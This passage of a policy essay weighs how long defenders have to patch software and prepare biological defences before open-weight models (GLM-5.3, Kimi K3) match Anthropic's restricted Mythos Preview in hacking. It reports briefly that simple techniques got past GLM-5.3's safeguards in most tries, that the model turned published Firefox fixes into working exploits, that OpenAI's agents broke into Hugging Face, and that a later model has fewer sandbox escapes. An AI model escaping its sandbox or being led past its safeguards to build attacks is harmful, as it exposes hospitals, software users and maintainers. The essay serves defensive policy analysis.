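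Z.ai has little reason to agree to such a wait. Baptista and Chen report that the company argues open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few companies controlling them. This is a serious argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

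The Chinese government might be easier to persuade than Z.ai, since Chinese companies and hospitals also run vulnerable software. American and Chinese participants in a Brookings and Tsinghua University dialogue have published essays on whether the two countries could work together against misuse by non-state groups. The US government would have to fix its own rules first. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for hacking risk does not seem to cover open models.

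### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, the company started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Attackers have to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a major advance at building exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend.

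| Date in 2026 | Event | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards | 2 |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 2 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3, with the weights due later that month | 3 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Nearly 5 |
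| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | 7 |

The buffer continued after the June release. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Fable's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model and that it kept the weights private.

People disagree about when an open model caught up. In July, SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* made an early claim that one had, but finding bugs is only part of an attack. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. TechInformed reports that in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of a simulated network attack on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

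GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers distrust open models. But Nathan Lambert, who usually defends open models, agrees that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold.

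Lee and Barry's result, however, suggests that GLM-5.3 still falls short of Mythos Preview. Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

GLM-5.3, a freely available model, can build working attacks by itself, which matters more to defenders than exact equality. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The useful buffer after Mythos Preview therefore lasted a little under five months.

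### How many flaws did defenders fix in time?

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but far fewer seem to have been fixed. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which makes about 4% fixed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November). The ledger may be missing some fixes. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). A company with thousands of engineers can evidently fix many flaws within a few months, but small teams of maintainers may fall behind.

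The damage so far is hard to judge. Early in the autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then strained emergency response teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the claim but admits he is nervous about it. He still expects a period of expensive repairs, in which attacks become more frequent but not different in kind.

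Lambert's comparison leaves out that defenders had nearly five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 came out and would have had none in April. But if they fixed only a small share of the known flaws in that time and the internet still works, the preparation may not have made much difference. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* also supports a moderate view. It reports that the number recorded passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That is still about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before.

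Meanwhile, the next buffer has begun with Anthropic's November model, which the company reports is better at discovering flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). If open models stay four to seven months behind, they will reach that level between March and June 2027, when many of the flaws found in 2026 may still be unpatched.

### Months for software, years for biology

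Whether a buffer of months is enough depends on how long the defence takes. The durations in the table are rough guesses.

| Danger | Main defence | Time needed | Is a six-month lag enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on browsers, phones and cloud services | Fixes that install themselves | Weeks to months | Usually |
| Attacks on hospital, factory and building systems | Replacing old equipment or isolating it from the internet | 2 to 10 years | No |
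| Help with making a known pathogen | Screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks | 1 to 3 years | Only with early warning |
| Help with designing a new pathogen | Vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens | 5 years or more | No |

Software suits a short buffer because the AI that finds a flaw can also help write the fix, and the fix costs almost nothing to copy. Software makers can also shorten D by delivering each fix on the day they publish it. The Firefox experiment worked because attackers could read the fixes before users received them, and same-day delivery would close that gap. It should also be easier than adding a month to China's lag.

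Old equipment is the exception, because even a two-year buffer would leave much of it exposed. An expert quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap hacking models to hit industrial machinery, security cameras and building controls hardest, since their owners often don't know what they have and rarely update it. A critic of open release told The Next Web that ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week but hospitals can't.

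Defending against biological threats is harder still, because a fix has to reach people's bodies, laboratories and warehouses. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, monitoring disease more widely, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens, though she stresses that she is not an expert. Researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades. More capable AI may speed up the laboratory work, but trials and factories will still take time.

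One of the biological buffers has probably run out. In early 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, and Toner treated the warning as the signal to start preparing. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2. CAISI puts its overall ability level with that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, and found that it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. Overall ability is only indirect evidence of ability in biology, and an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. But if GLM-5.2 can give novices the help OpenAI warned about, defenders had about 16 months after the warning to prepare.

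By this test, hacking requires little denial at any one time. For an ability that already exists (A = 0) and needs half a year of repairs (N = 0.5), the required duration is below zero when R is one year, because defenders would finish the repairs before newly bought chips helped Chinese developers. For a hacking ability that first appears in 2030, it is about three and a half years. The coalition can plausibly last that long, and if it broke up sooner, defenders would keep the repairs they had already made.

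By the same calculation, a biological defence that takes five years to build requires four years of denial from today. The coalition might hold for that long, but it wouldn't help, because Chinese developers would reach the capability within two years, while denial was still in force. Even on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, delaying them by five years would require the United States to have 243 times as much compute as China. Governments that want protection against engineered pathogens therefore have to start building it years before the capability appears, regardless of chip supply.
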